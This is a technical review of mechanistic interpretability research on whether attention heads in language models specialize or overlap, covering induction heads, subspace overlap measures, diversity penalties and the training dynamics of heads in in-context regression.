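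Lorsa and autoencoders can also divide a single function into many. Each Lorsa unit or autoencoder feature writes along one direction, but a head that copies any token must be able to write along many. Kissane and colleagues found 586 features in the two-layer model that came mainly from one induction head, and 450 of them passed a test for induction, each for its own token or set of tokens. It is simpler to describe these as one rule for finding the earlier match and one circuit that copies whatever followed it than as 450 functions. Luger and colleagues likewise suggest that copying by induction may be better understood as a single behavior.

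If one general function appears as hundreds of units, the share of Lorsa units that draw on several heads doesn't measure the share of functions that do. There may also be no natural way to group the units. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their features by how much each relied on the different heads and found a smooth range of group sizes. They had expected many small groups for narrow rules and a few large ones for copying.

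Induction is also the best case for treating heads as the units of work. He et al. measured how much each head in Pythia-160M contributes to it. Head 5.0 scored 4.00, compared with 0.89 for head 4.6 and 0.62 for head 5.7. Jermyn et al. similarly found that their induction features relied mainly on known induction heads. But an induction head can have other roles. The one in the two-layer model also contributed to features for completing computer code that were unrelated to induction.

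### Do different inputs use different heads?

GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5, which look redundant at first. Kissane and colleagues noticed that the features of head 5.1 mostly involved matches of at least two tokens, such as completing "A B C … A B" with "C". They tested both heads on random sequences and measured how much each attended to the token that had followed the earlier match. With a one-token match, head 5.1 put less than 0.3 of its attention on that token and head 5.5 put about 0.7. With longer matches, head 5.1's attention to the token also rose above 0.7.

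The difference held in ordinary text. The researchers took passages with long matches and replaced one token so that only a single token still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still gave it 0.43. The heads' inputs overlap because both handle long matches, so someone who tested only long matches would have taken them for duplicates.

A head may respond to information that isn't apparent from the visible tokens. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of the "a", and the later head appears to respond to places that don't belong together. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

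*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models process rare and common words differently. Each text contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again. The model had to predict the target. All the words in a text came from one of four frequency bands, or from a control set that followed the words' natural frequencies.

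For each of these five conditions, the researchers searched for the model's circuit, in the broader sense of the connections between heads and other components that a task depends on. Their algorithm replaced the signal on one connection at a time with the signal from a text in which the second set of five words was random. If the model's prediction barely changed, the algorithm dropped the connection. The researchers ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

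Most of the circuits' apparent specialization came from variation in the search that found them. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different bands shared 37% of their combined connections, while circuits from repeated searches on the same band shared 39%. Across the five models, the difference between these two percentages was 1 to 3 points.

On their own, the connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of the circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. But connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Redundant routes could explain the difference. If either of two routes is sufficient, the algorithm might keep the first in three conditions and the second in the other two. The connections common to all five conditions would then include neither route, while those common to at least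 three would include the first. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider such redundancy consistent with their results but not proven.

They also added the connections found in only one condition to those common to all five. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in the condition where the connections were found and by 73.3 points in the others. Connections that served only rare words should have done little for common ones. The researchers call this *phantom specialization*, meaning that the circuits differ in structure but there is no reliable evidence that they do different things. The small advantage in the original condition disappeared when the researchers set the removed signals to zero instead of replacing them with signals from another text. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, the circuits again transferred almost fully between bands.

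Word frequency made some difference. In all five models, the prediction settled at a later layer for rare words than for common ones. In Pythia-1.4B, the larger circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands reached 72% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the circuits' difference in size. The gap did not recur consistently in the agreement task, where circuits for rarer words weren't systematically larger.

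### What the swaps can and can't show

Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran *interchange tests*, which don't depend on the extracted circuits. They ran the model on two texts, one with rare words and one with common words. At a chosen layer, they replaced the residual stream at the final position of one text with the residual stream from the same place in the other. If the model uses compatible representations for the two kinds of text, it should then predict the target of the text the residual stream came from.

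In the four larger models, swaps at the best layer changed the prediction to the other text's target at least 94% of the time. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Swaps in the first three layers never changed the prediction in this way, so the result depends on information that the model computes later.

The interchange tests show that the states are compatible, but not that the same heads produced them. If one group of heads copied rare words and another copied common words, but both wrote the answer in the same format, the swaps would work just as well. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the swaps worked best at the final layer, where the residual stream already contains most of the information that determines the prediction.

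The connections that the circuits share are better evidence against separate heads. All 25 heads in Pythia-1.4B with the attention pattern of an induction head were in the part of the circuit shared by all five conditions. Previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before and supply the information that induction heads match on, were also unusually common there in every model. Keeping every outgoing connection of the components in this shared part raised accuracy in Pythia-1.4B by 85 percentage points. The circuits therefore seem to differ less in which heads they use than in which connections between heads the algorithm happened to keep.

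To check that their method could detect real specialization, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the text or recall it from a memorized table, depending on the first token. As expected, the circuits for copying and recall didn't transfer to each other. But copying relied on attention heads, while recall relied on the networks that process each position separately. The control therefore doesn't show that the method would detect two groups of heads in the same layer that copy different words.

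Removing single heads and testing the model on both sets of inputs, as one could with Adler's layers, would give a more direct answer. Even a negative result would not rule out a division of labor within heads. The method of Bayat Makou and colleagues treats each head as a single component and makes one decision per connection for all positions in the text. If a head handled rare words along some directions and common words along others, the method would show both as the same connection.

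## How far the heads of a layer overlap in space

In trained models, the heads of a layer read their queries and keys from subspaces of the residual stream that overlap more than random ones would. One might instead expect separate directions if heads divide the work to avoid interfering with one another. The excess overlap is much smaller for values and outputs. Heads can read the same directions and still do different work, so the overlap alone doesn't make them redundant.

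### Overlap and its chance level

A head of width d_k computes its queries from a subspace of d_k dimensions. To compare the query subspaces of two heads, pick one direction from each so that the angle between them is as small as possible. Then pick the closest remaining pair, keeping each new direction perpendicular to those already picked from its subspace, and continue until there are d_k pairs. The angles θ₁, θ₂, … within these pairs are the *principal angles*, and the overlap is the average of their squared cosines:

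overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + …) / d_k

The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Two planes that meet along a line at 60° have principal angles of 0° and 60°, so their overlap is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

Random subspaces fall in between, with an average overlap of d_k/d, where d is the width of the residual stream. This is because a random unit vector has, on average, a fraction d_k/d of its squared length inside any given subspace of d_k dimensions. GPT-2 small has 12 heads of width 64 in each layer and a residual stream of width 768. Since 12 × 64 = 768, the heads could fill the stream without overlapping. Random heads would have an average overlap of 64/768 ≈ 0.083.

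Xiao, Sui and Ruan (2026), in *Flag Varieties*, measured the overlap of every pair of query subspaces within each layer of two language models:

| Model | Heads × width | Stream width | Chance level | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 12 × 64 | 768 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| GPT-2 small, trained | 12 × 64 | 768 | 0.083 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained | 32 × 64 | 2,048 | 0.031 | 0.100 |

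In the trained models, the heads overlapped more than chance in every layer. In GPT-2 small, the overlap was about 0.149 in the first layer and 0.234 in the last. The overlap in the untrained model matched the chance level, so the excess comes from training.

An overlap of 0.188 is more than twice the chance level but far from 1. Two heads would have this overlap if they shared 12 of their 64 directions exactly and the rest were perpendicular. The chance level corresponds to about five shared directions.

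The average also doesn't show how the overlap is distributed among the pairs. Suppose a layer of GPT-2 small had two groups of four heads, with identical query subspaces within each group and perpendicular subspaces otherwise. Then 12 of the 66 pairs would have an overlap of 1 and the rest 0, for an average of 0.182. A layer in which every pair overlapped slightly could have the same average. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a few identical heads from many that partly overlap.

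A bigger problem is that the chance level assumes all directions in the residual stream are equally useful to read. If the useful information in GPT-2 small occupied only 340 of the 768 dimensions, heads reading random directions within those 340 would have an average overlap of 64/340 ≈ 0.188. The same calculation for Llama-3.2-1B gives 640 of 2,048 dimensions. The heads might therefore overlap because they all read from the dimensions that carry useful information, without any tendency to duplicate one another.

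The angles also depend on the choice of coordinates. Before the heads read the residual stream, a normalization step usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. Counting this multiplication as part of the head's weights changes the angles, although the model computes the same thing. Xiao and colleagues prove that only the number of dimensions two subspaces share exactly stays the same under every change of coordinates. That number is less useful in practice, because subspaces that nearly coincide may share no direction exactly.

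### Weight decay and identical heads

Xiao and colleagues propose that weight decay could make heads overlap. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, which in the simplest case is equivalent to adding a penalty on the sum of their squares. Write W₁ and W₂ for the query matrices of two heads, and ‖W‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Then

‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² = ½‖W₁ + W₂‖² + ½‖W₁ − W₂‖²

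If the sum W₁ + W₂ is fixed, the penalty is smallest when the two matrices are equal. For example, if two weights must add up to 2, the penalty is 1² + 1² = 2 when they are equal, but 2² + 0² = 4 when one is 2 and the other is 0.

The argument depends on a fixed sum, but a real attention layer has no such constraint. Each head compares its queries with its own keys and applies its own softmax. The sum of the query matrices would determine the result only if the heads had the same keys and the layer added their raw scores. If one head attends to the previous token and another to the first token of the text, giving both the average of their query matrices would preserve the sum but ruin both attention patterns. Xiao and colleagues present the result as an insight from a toy model and leave open how far it applies to full attention.

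Including the other three matrices can reverse the preference. Suppose each matrix of a head is a single number, and one head does a job with all four numbers equal to 1. The penalty is 4. If two heads share the job equally, each needs the same attention pattern and half the output. Their query and key weights stay at 1, while their value and output weights fall to √½, so that the product of the last two is ½. The penalty for each head is then 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ = 3, for a total of 6, so leaving the second head empty gives a lower penalty than making it a copy of the first.

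The measured overlaps don't test the mechanism, because Xiao and colleagues did not compare models trained with different amounts of weight decay. They also predict that overlap grows during training, but they looked only at finished models.

### Keys become predictable from other keys

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks how overlap grows during training and extends the comparison to keys and values. It also uses a different measure, which takes into account how the model uses its directions. The researchers ran models on ordinary web text and tried to predict one head's key, query or value vectors as a linear function of the corresponding vectors in a few other heads, from the same layer or earlier ones. They report R², the share of the variation that the prediction explains.

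In Llama-3.1-8B, three well-chosen heads predicted another head's keys with an average R² of 0.71, and five reached 0.76. Two to five heads also predicted many heads well in Falcon3-10B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-32B.

R² can be high even when two subspaces don't overlap. If two perpendicular directions in the residual stream always vary together, what one head reads from the first can predict what another head reads from the second. A direction along which the stream never varies counts fully in the overlap but has no effect on R².

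If the residual stream varied equally in all directions, the two measures would have the same chance level, and one random head would explain a share d_k/d of another's keys. For Llama-3.1-8B this is 128/4,096 ≈ 0.03, in line with the average of less than 0.05 that the researchers found before training. Five random heads together would explain about 0.16, which is a fairer baseline than zero for the figure of 0.76.

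The researchers then examined saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of training. For each layer, they added up the dimensions of the heads' separate subspaces and subtracted the number of dimensions the heads span together. After 100 steps, this difference was below five for keys, queries and values. It then grew fastest for keys, more slowly for queries, and hardly at all for values. The best predictors of a head were usually in other layers at first, but after 50,000 to 100,000 steps most were in its own layer.

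*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* shows that value subspaces don't come to share whole dimensions the way key subspaces do. It also describes the value subspaces as nearly orthogonal throughout, but this measure can't establish that. Two lines score zero whether they are perpendicular or only 10° apart, because they span two dimensions in both cases.

Weight decay alone doesn't easily explain this difference, because it usually applies to value matrices too. The researchers suggest that heads may align because their updates come from the same inputs. Every update to a key matrix is a combination of residual stream vectors, so the heads all move toward directions that those vectors occupy. But this is also true of value matrices, so it doesn't easily explain the difference either. The difference may arise because many heads need to recognize the same properties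 of a token while moving different information from it, though the measurements don't test this.

Replacing the vectors with their predictions tests more directly whether the shared structure makes them redundant. The researchers wanted to save memory by storing keys and values for only some heads and reconstructing the rest. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 36.8% accuracy on a set of math tests. Reconstructing half of the keys reduced this to 34.8%, reconstructing half of the values reduced it to 32.5%, and doing both reduced it to 30.0%.

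Keys are therefore easier to replace than values, but the part the prediction misses still matters. On five broader benchmarks, reconstructing half of the keys and half of the values reduced the model's average score from 55.7% to 45.8%. Even a perfect reconstruction of a head's keys wouldn't make the head redundant, because the head still combines those keys with its own queries and values.

### Shared directions, different work

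Two heads can have exactly the same query and key subspaces and attend to different tokens. Let n be a direction that marks names and v a perpendicular direction that marks verbs. Consider two QK circuits:

- head A: n nᵀ + v vᵀ
- head B: n vᵀ + v nᵀ

Both heads read n and v in their queries and keys, so their query subspaces have an overlap of 1, and so do their key subspaces. But when the query is a name, head A attends to other names, while head B attends to verbs. The heads can differ in this way because the subspaces determine which properties a head can use, but not how its QK circuit pairs them.

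Position can also separate heads that read the same directions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* decomposes the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that each read along one direction. In the second layer, a query piece and a key piece, both active on almost every token, together produce attention to the previous token and other recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced this attention in all of those heads.

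The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, directing attention to earlier boundaries in the text at a distance that depends on the head. One head attends to boundaries many tokens back, two attend to boundaries a few tokens back, and another attends only weakly to very recent ones. The model rotates queries and keys according to their positions, so the effect of a match along the same pair of directions can vary with distance.

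The researchers next asked whether the heads that attend to recent tokens also move the same information. They compared the OV circuits of these heads using two matrices per head:

M_read = W_OVᵀ W_OV

M_write = W_OV W_OVᵀ

The similarity of two heads is the cosine similarity of their matrices, flattened into vectors. This measure gives more weight to directions that a head reads or writes strongly, which the overlap from principal angles does not. The researchers also weighted directions in the residual stream by how much the model's activations varied along them.

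These choices change the chance level. The heads have width 128 in a stream of width 768, so the chance level with principal angles would be 128/768 ≈ 0.167. For random heads, the similarity of M matrices averages about 128/(768 + 128 + 1) ≈ 0.143 before the data weighting. No simple formula gives the average with the weighting, so the researchers simulated random heads. Unlike the chance level for query overlap, this baseline takes into account that the heads may all read from the busiest part of the stream.

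For attention to recent tokens, the heads' reading directions were about as similar as expected by chance or slightly less so, and their writing directions were at about chance or slightly above it. For attention to boundaries, the reading directions were also not very similar, but the writing directions were somewhat more similar than expected by chance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests that using several heads lets the model read more information from the previous token than one head could. This is a plausible reason to divide the work, and it depends more on the limited width of a head than on competition between attention patterns.

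The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this is weak. An overlap at the level of chance is also still some overlap. If training strongly favored keeping the heads' information apart, their subspaces could be much closer to perpendicular than random ones are.

### When to count every direction equally

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) also uses principal angles, but sums the squared cosines without dividing by d_k. Its Projection Kernel therefore ranges from 0 to 64 in GPT-2 small and averages 64²/768 ≈ 5.3 for random subspaces. If two subspaces share some directions exactly and are otherwise perpendicular, the kernel equals the number of shared directions. It uses only the weights and counts all directions equally, including any that the model rarely uses.

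They applied it mainly to heads in different layers, comparing the directions an earlier head writes to with those a later head reads from for its queries, keys or values. High overlap in this case suggests that the earlier head passes information to the later one. In GPT-2 small, they found high scores between previous-token heads and the induction heads that rely on them. The score was also high between head 8.10, which helps steer the model away from the repeated name in sentences about Mary and John, and the name mover head 9.6.

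The Composition Score, an older measure than the Projection Kernel, gives more weight to directions that a head reads or writes strongly. The two measures ranked all pairs of heads similarly, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89, but among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations were only between −0.25 and 0.19. The choice of whether to weight directions therefore matters most for the pairs that researchers are most likely to investigate. The Projection Kernel picked out more of the heads already known to take part in the name task, which is some evidence that giving strong directions more weight can obscure a broader overlap.

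Comparing heads' outputs avoids having to choose how much weight to give each direction, because directions that a head doesn't use on the test texts contribute nothing. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared head outputs in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of 16 query heads each. Within a layer, the cosine similarity between heads' outputs varied widely, and in most layers at least one pair was nearly perpendicular. When they converted each head's output into next-token predictions, the heads in middle and late layers favored many different tokens.

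These results rule out a layer of 16 copies but not a layer with some duplicates, because the smallest similarity among the 120 pairs of heads can be near zero even if several other pairs are identical. Heads with perpendicular outputs can also carry the same information. A causal test by Tan and colleagues gives stronger evidence that heads have different functions. Only 29 of the 448 heads were critical for finding a fact hidden in a long text, and many layers contained both critical and replaceable heads.

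### Penalizing similar heads

If overlap between heads wastes capacity, a model should improve when training discourages it. *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization* (2018) tested this by adding a penalty to the training loss for similar input subspaces, similar outputs, attention to the same positions, or a combination of these. With the penalty, the smaller of two standard transformer designs performed about as well as the larger one and trained nearly twice as fast.

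More recent results are less consistent. Chakrabarti and Balachundar (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game*, argue that ordinary training leaves heads redundant because it doesn't penalize a head for duplicating another. They fine-tuned a small language model with one penalty that reduces correlations between heads and another that limits how much the heads encode. Compared with fine-tuning without the penalties, this improved scores on six hallucination tests by an average of 8% and left scores on knowledge tests almost unchanged. The older disagreement penalty improved the hallucination scores by only 1.5%.

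The improvement doesn't show that heads work best when they are all as different as possible. Chakrabarti and Balachundar measured the coupling between two heads as the similarity of their output matrices multiplied by the similarity of the training signals they receive. After fine-tuning, coupling increased within some groups of heads and barely changed on average between groups. The measure also has a weakness, because rotating a head's value vectors and undoing the rotation in its output matrix changes its coupling to other heads without changing what the head does.

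On a small task of classifying gestures from motion data, *Efficient Neural Controlled Differential Equations via Attentive Kernel Smoothing* (2026) penalized heads for having similar attention scores. The heads became more diverse, but one model's accuracy fell from 92.05% to 87.50%. That model's five heads already started with different settings for how much to smooth the data, so they may have been diverse enough without the penalty. The model is also specialized for time series, so the result may not carry over to language models.

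Heads can also satisfy a penalty on overlap by becoming useless. *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) penalizes the covariance between heads' attention patterns, which is high when two heads give more weight than average to the same positions. The researchers warn that too strong a penalty can shrink the queries and keys toward zero, so that every head spreads its attention evenly. The covariance is then zero even though the heads' attention patterns are identical, because no head deviates from its average. They therefore also require each head's attention to vary enough to prevent this.

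Redundant heads can also avoid a penalty on similar outputs by writing along perpendicular directions, so greater diversity doesn't guarantee that the heads are easier to interpret. The gains in these experiments are in task performance.

Changing the attention mechanism can reduce similarity between heads without a penalty. In differential attention, a head subtracts one attention pattern from another, which can cancel attention that both patterns give to irrelevant tokens. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) found that these heads were less similar than ordinary heads in both their attention scores and the features they produced. Using fewer, wider heads did not have this effect.

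One can also separate the features instead of the heads. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) found that the features of a two-billion-parameter language model did not become nearly perpendicular without a penalty, and that adding one brought them closer to perpendicular without significantly changing accuracy on the GSM8K math problems. This addresses interference between features more directly than pushing heads apart, because heads can still share features that they use for different purposes.

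## Assigning regression tasks to heads

Attention heads in the same layer can learn different tasks during training even without a penalty for being similar. When the tasks are regression problems, researchers can follow this process step by step because the equations that govern training are simple enough to solve approximately. The solutions predict how many heads a task should get and sometimes the order of learning, but several of them depend heavily on the starting weights.

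### Regression inside a prompt

In-context learning means that a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In in-context linear regression, the prompt holds L example pairs (x_l, y_l) and a new input x_q. Each input is a list of d numbers, and each output follows the same rule:

y_l = β · x_l + noise

The model has to predict the output for x_q. Because every prompt comes with new coefficients β, the weights can only store a method for estimating them from the examples.

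A simple method multiplies each example's output by the dot product of its input with the new input, then averages:

prediction = (1/L) Σ_l y_l (x_l · x_q)

If the input coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of y_l x_l approaches β as L grows, so the prediction approaches β · x_q. The formula is equivalent to one step of gradient descent on the examples, starting from a weight vector of zero.

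An attention head similarly weights the examples by a dot product and adds them up. But softmax makes every weight positive, while the formula gives negative weights to examples whose dot product with the new input is negative.

### Two heads that subtract

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer softmax models with up to four heads on prompts of 40 examples with five input coordinates. Each trained head came down to two numbers. The attention strength ω multiplies the dot products s_l = x_l · x_q before softmax turns them into weights p_l, and the output strength μ multiplies the weighted average of the outputs:

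head output = μ Σ_l p_l y_l

When ω is small, exp(ω s_l) ≈ 1 + ω s_l. Writing s̄ and ȳ for the averages over the examples, this gives

p_l ≈ (1/L) [1 + ω(s_l − s̄)]

head output ≈ μȳ + (μω/L) Σ_l (s_l − s̄) y_l

The term μȳ is unwanted because it doesn't depend on the new input. A second head with strengths −ω and −μ contributes −μȳ and the same second term. The constants cancel, and the pair outputs

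(2μω/L) Σ_l (s_l − s̄) y_l

This is the regression formula with the dot products measured from their average and the result scaled by 2μω. The ω² terms also cancel, so the approximation is more accurate than the expansion implies.

For example, let β = (1, 2) with no noise. The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, 1) have outputs 3 and 1, and the correct output for the new input (1, 0) is 1. With ω = 0.1 and μ = 5, the positive head's weighted average is 2.100 and the negative head's is 1.900. The prediction is five times the difference, or 0.997, whereas the positive head alone would give 10.5.

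In the trained two-head model, the attention strengths were about ±0.13 and the output strengths about ±3.5. The scale 2μω was 0.89, close to the theoretical best of 0.88 for these prompts. A single head learned ω ≈ 0.52 and μ ≈ 1.42. Because it can't cancel μȳ, it has to keep μ small and compensate with a larger ω, which makes its attention weights too nonlinear for the linear approximation to hold. According to the approximate loss formula of He and colleagues, the best single head has an error of about 0.27 beyond the unavoidable noise and the best pair about 0.12, compared with 1 for always answering zero. *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression* (2024) had already proved that several softmax heads can reach a strictly lower loss than one.

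Adding more heads brought no improvement. In models with three or four heads, the output strengths of the positive heads still added up to about 3.5, and those of the negative heads to about −3.5. In one four-head run, head 2 was positive, heads 1 and 3 were negative, and head 4's output strength shrank to zero. Whether a run produced an unused head depended on the random seed. The task therefore determines the total strength for each sign, but not how the heads of that sign divide it.

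The signs arise early in training. Each update moves μ in the direction of ω and ω in the direction of μ, so a head's two numbers end up with the same sign. Another part of the update lowers every head's μ by the same amount when the sum of μ across heads is positive and raises it when the sum is negative, which leaves the layer with heads of both signs. The pairing doesn't require the exponential in softmax. When He et al. replaced it with other functions that are nearly linear around zero, such as 1 + tanh(x), they again found a positive and a negative head with a combined scale close to 1.

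### How one head can take over a task

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, put several regression tasks into every prompt. Each example has one output per task, and each output depends on its own block of input coordinates (after a fixed rotation). With 30 inputs and three tasks, task 1 might use inputs 1–10, task 2 inputs 11–20, and task 3 inputs 21–30. The blocks stay the same from prompt to prompt, while the coefficients change.

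They prove that, for each task, the head with an initial lead takes over. The proof idealizes training as infinitely small steps on unlimited data, with normally distributed inputs and long prompts. It also places strict conditions on the model:

- There are at least as many heads as tasks.
- Every head's weights are already aligned with the blocks, treat all inputs in a block alike, and ignore the examples' outputs when computing attention.
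- All attention strengths start at the same small positive value, ω₀.
- All output strengths start small and positive, and for each task one head leads every other head by at least a fixed fraction.

Training then goes through three stages. During the *warm-up*, the loss falls slowly while the leads grow. Write ω* and μ* for the leading head's strengths on a task, and ω and μ for another head's. With time suitably rescaled,

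rate of change of log(μ*/μ) ≈ λ d_i (ω* − ω)

rate of change of log(ω*/ω) ≈ λ (μ* − μ) / √d_e

where λ is the variance of the task's coefficients, d_i is the number of inputs in its block, and d_e is the width of a head. The leader's larger output strength makes its attention strength grow faster, which in turn widens its lead in output strength.

The heads also interfere with one another, since each head's output strength grows more slowly when other heads already contribute to the task. During the warm-up, while their attention patterns are still similar, this interference slows all the heads almost equally, so it does not determine which head takes the task.

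In the *emergence* stage, the leader's strengths rise sharply and the task's loss drops. The wait before this stage is proportional to 1/ω₀, so halving the starting attention strength doubles the wait. Tasks with a stronger signal have a shorter wait, so the order in which tasks are learned is predictable. In the *convergence* stage, ω* approaches 1/√d_i and the other heads' contributions to the task become negligible.

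For every head to end up with one task, each task also needs a different leader. Chen and colleagues simulated three heads and three tasks, with head 1 starting ahead on task 1, head 2 on task 2, and head 3 on task 3. If the starting strengths were drawn independently at random, the three leaders would differ only 3!/3³ ≈ 22% of the time. Otherwise, one head would lead on at least two tasks, and its single attention pattern would have to serve all of them unless another head caught up.

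### When one head per task is not the best division

The starting conditions also prevent heads from forming opposite-signed pairs. Each head's queries and keys start equal and stay equal, so its attention strengths can't become negative. If there are twice as many heads as tasks, half the heads end up doing almost nothing.

The approximate loss formula of Chen and colleagues can be used to compare this outcome with the alternatives. Suppose two tasks each use half of 30 inputs, and a prompt contains 100 noise-free examples. Always answering zero would give an error of 1. The figures for pairs assume very small attention strengths.

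| Arrangement | Heads used | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|
| One head for both tasks | 1 | 0.45 |
| One head per task | 2 | 0.29 |
| One opposite-signed pair for both tasks | 2 | 0.23 |
| One opposite-signed pair per task | 4 | 0.13 |

With two heads, sharing both across the tasks works better than giving each head its own task. A shared pair picks up errors from the 15 inputs that are irrelevant to each task, but canceling the constant term reduces the error by more than these inputs add. This is consistent with the theory, which shows only that one head per task is within a constant factor of the best error for a certain class of weights. With four heads, the layer can both cancel the constant term and separate the tasks' inputs.

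He and colleagues found these arrangements in models that started from ordinary random weights. Task 1 used inputs 1–4 and task 2 used inputs 3–6, so the tasks shared inputs 3 and 4. With one head, that head served both tasks, with an attention strength of about 0.5 on the shared inputs and 0.42 on the others. With two heads, the heads formed one positive–negative pair that served both tasks. With four heads, heads 1 and 2 formed a pair for task 1, and heads 3 and 4 formed a pair for task 2.

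With two heads and two tasks, the heads therefore split the tasks cleanly in the theory but shared them fully in the experiment. The experiment differed from the theory in both the starting weights and the overlap between tasks, so it doesn't isolate the cause. The errors in the table suggest that sharing the two heads would work better even without overlap.

### Two tasks and three heads

He and colleagues expect the pattern to hold for any number of tasks N. With at least 2N heads, each task should get its own group of two or more heads. With more than 2 but fewer than 2N, some heads should serve several tasks. They tested this only for N = 2, where the intermediate case is exactly three heads, and the arrangement of those heads varied between runs.

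In the run they describe, all three heads contributed to both tasks. Head 1 was negative and served mainly task 2, while head 2 was positive and served mainly task 1. Head 3 was negative for task 1 and positive for task 2. The following weights are invented but have nearly the same arrangement. Attention strengths are multiples of a small number γ, and output strengths are multiples of 1/(3γ):

| | Attention to inputs 1–2 | Attention to inputs 3–4 | Attention to inputs 5–6 | Output to task 1 | Output to task 2 |
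|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Head 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Head 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The output strengths for each task add up to zero, so the constant terms cancel. To find how much task 1 uses a group of inputs, multiply each head's attention strength for that group by its output strength for task 1, add the three products, and divide by 3:

- inputs 1–2: (0 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1
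- inputs 3–4: (1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1
- inputs 5–6: (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0

Task 1 therefore uses inputs 1–4 with full weight and ignores inputs 5–6, although heads 1 and 3 both use inputs 5–6 to decide where to attend. By the same calculation, task 2 ignores inputs 1–2 and uses inputs 3–6 with full weight. The layer makes approximately the same predictions as two separate pairs of heads, but with three heads instead of four. As in the toy models of attention superposition, no single head computes either answer.

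Counting equations suggests that sharing could save more heads when there are more tasks. For each task, the output strengths must add up to zero, which leaves H − 1 independent ways to combine H heads. N tasks that use different sets of inputs need N independent combinations, so N + 1 heads should be enough when γ is very small. Ten tasks would need 11 heads, compared with 20 if each task had its own pair.

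But the count includes only the first-order terms of the expansion. The ω² terms cancel exactly in a pair, but in the three-head example they become negligible only as γ shrinks. This is a reason to expect training to favor pairs when there are enough heads, even though the first-order terms also allow many shared arrangements. This has not been tested in models with more than two tasks.

### Learning one direction at a time

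Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, removed softmax, which allows attention weights to be negative and eliminates the unwanted constant. What remains to divide among the heads is the input space. When queries and keys have width 1, each head contributes

v (k · c)(q · x_q), where c = (1/L) Σ_l y_l x_l

Here k and q are lists of d numbers and v is the head's output strength. Such a head can use only one direction of the input, so a layer needs d heads to use all d directions.

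The *principal directions* of the inputs are the perpendicular directions along which the coordinates vary independently, ranked by variance. Zhang and colleagues trained four heads on four-dimensional inputs with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 along these directions. Starting from small random weights, the model learned the directions in that order, with one head aligning with each. The theory predicts successive plateaus in the loss at about 1.00, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, and a final loss of 0.14. All six training runs matched these values well.

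Each plateau is a saddle, a point where the loss is flat but can still fall, so training slows there before escaping. Each subset of the four directions corresponds to a point where training could stop or stall, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such points. From small starting weights, training passes through only five of them: those for no directions, the first, the first two, the first three, and all four.

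The order follows from how a head grows. Once its k and q point along a direction with variance λ, and while its weights are still small, its output strength approximately obeys

rate of change of v = λ²v²

The solution is v₀/(1 − λ²v₀t), which starts to grow rapidly around t = 1/(λ²v₀). Halving the variance therefore quadruples the wait. Once a head learns a direction, that direction disappears from the remaining error, so the error no longer drives other heads to learn it.

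The starting weights determine which head learns which direction, and this kind of growth magnifies small leads. If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.009 along the same direction, the second has reached only about 0.08 by the time the first reaches 0.9.

Heads don't need to divide the directions cleanly to reach a low loss, because two heads that each handle a mixture of two directions can produce the same sum as two heads that handle one each. Training with small starting weights leads each head to handle one direction. Larger starting weights shorten the plateaus, and with the largest that Zhang and colleagues tried, the loss fell smoothly from the beginning.

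### What merging keys and queries removes

Theorists often treat a head's QK circuit as a single trainable matrix to simplify the equations. Zhang and colleagues show that this changes the course of training. With one full-size merged matrix per head, the loss has a single plateau and a single abrupt drop, and the model learns all the directions together, though it still arrives at the same predictor.

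Their equations also imply that the heads no longer specialize. Each head's merged matrix changes at a rate equal to the head's output strength times an error matrix shared by all heads. Early in training, every head grows exponentially at the same rate, so a 10-to-9 ratio between two heads stays the same. Heads with small starting weights therefore end up as nearly exact scaled copies of one another.

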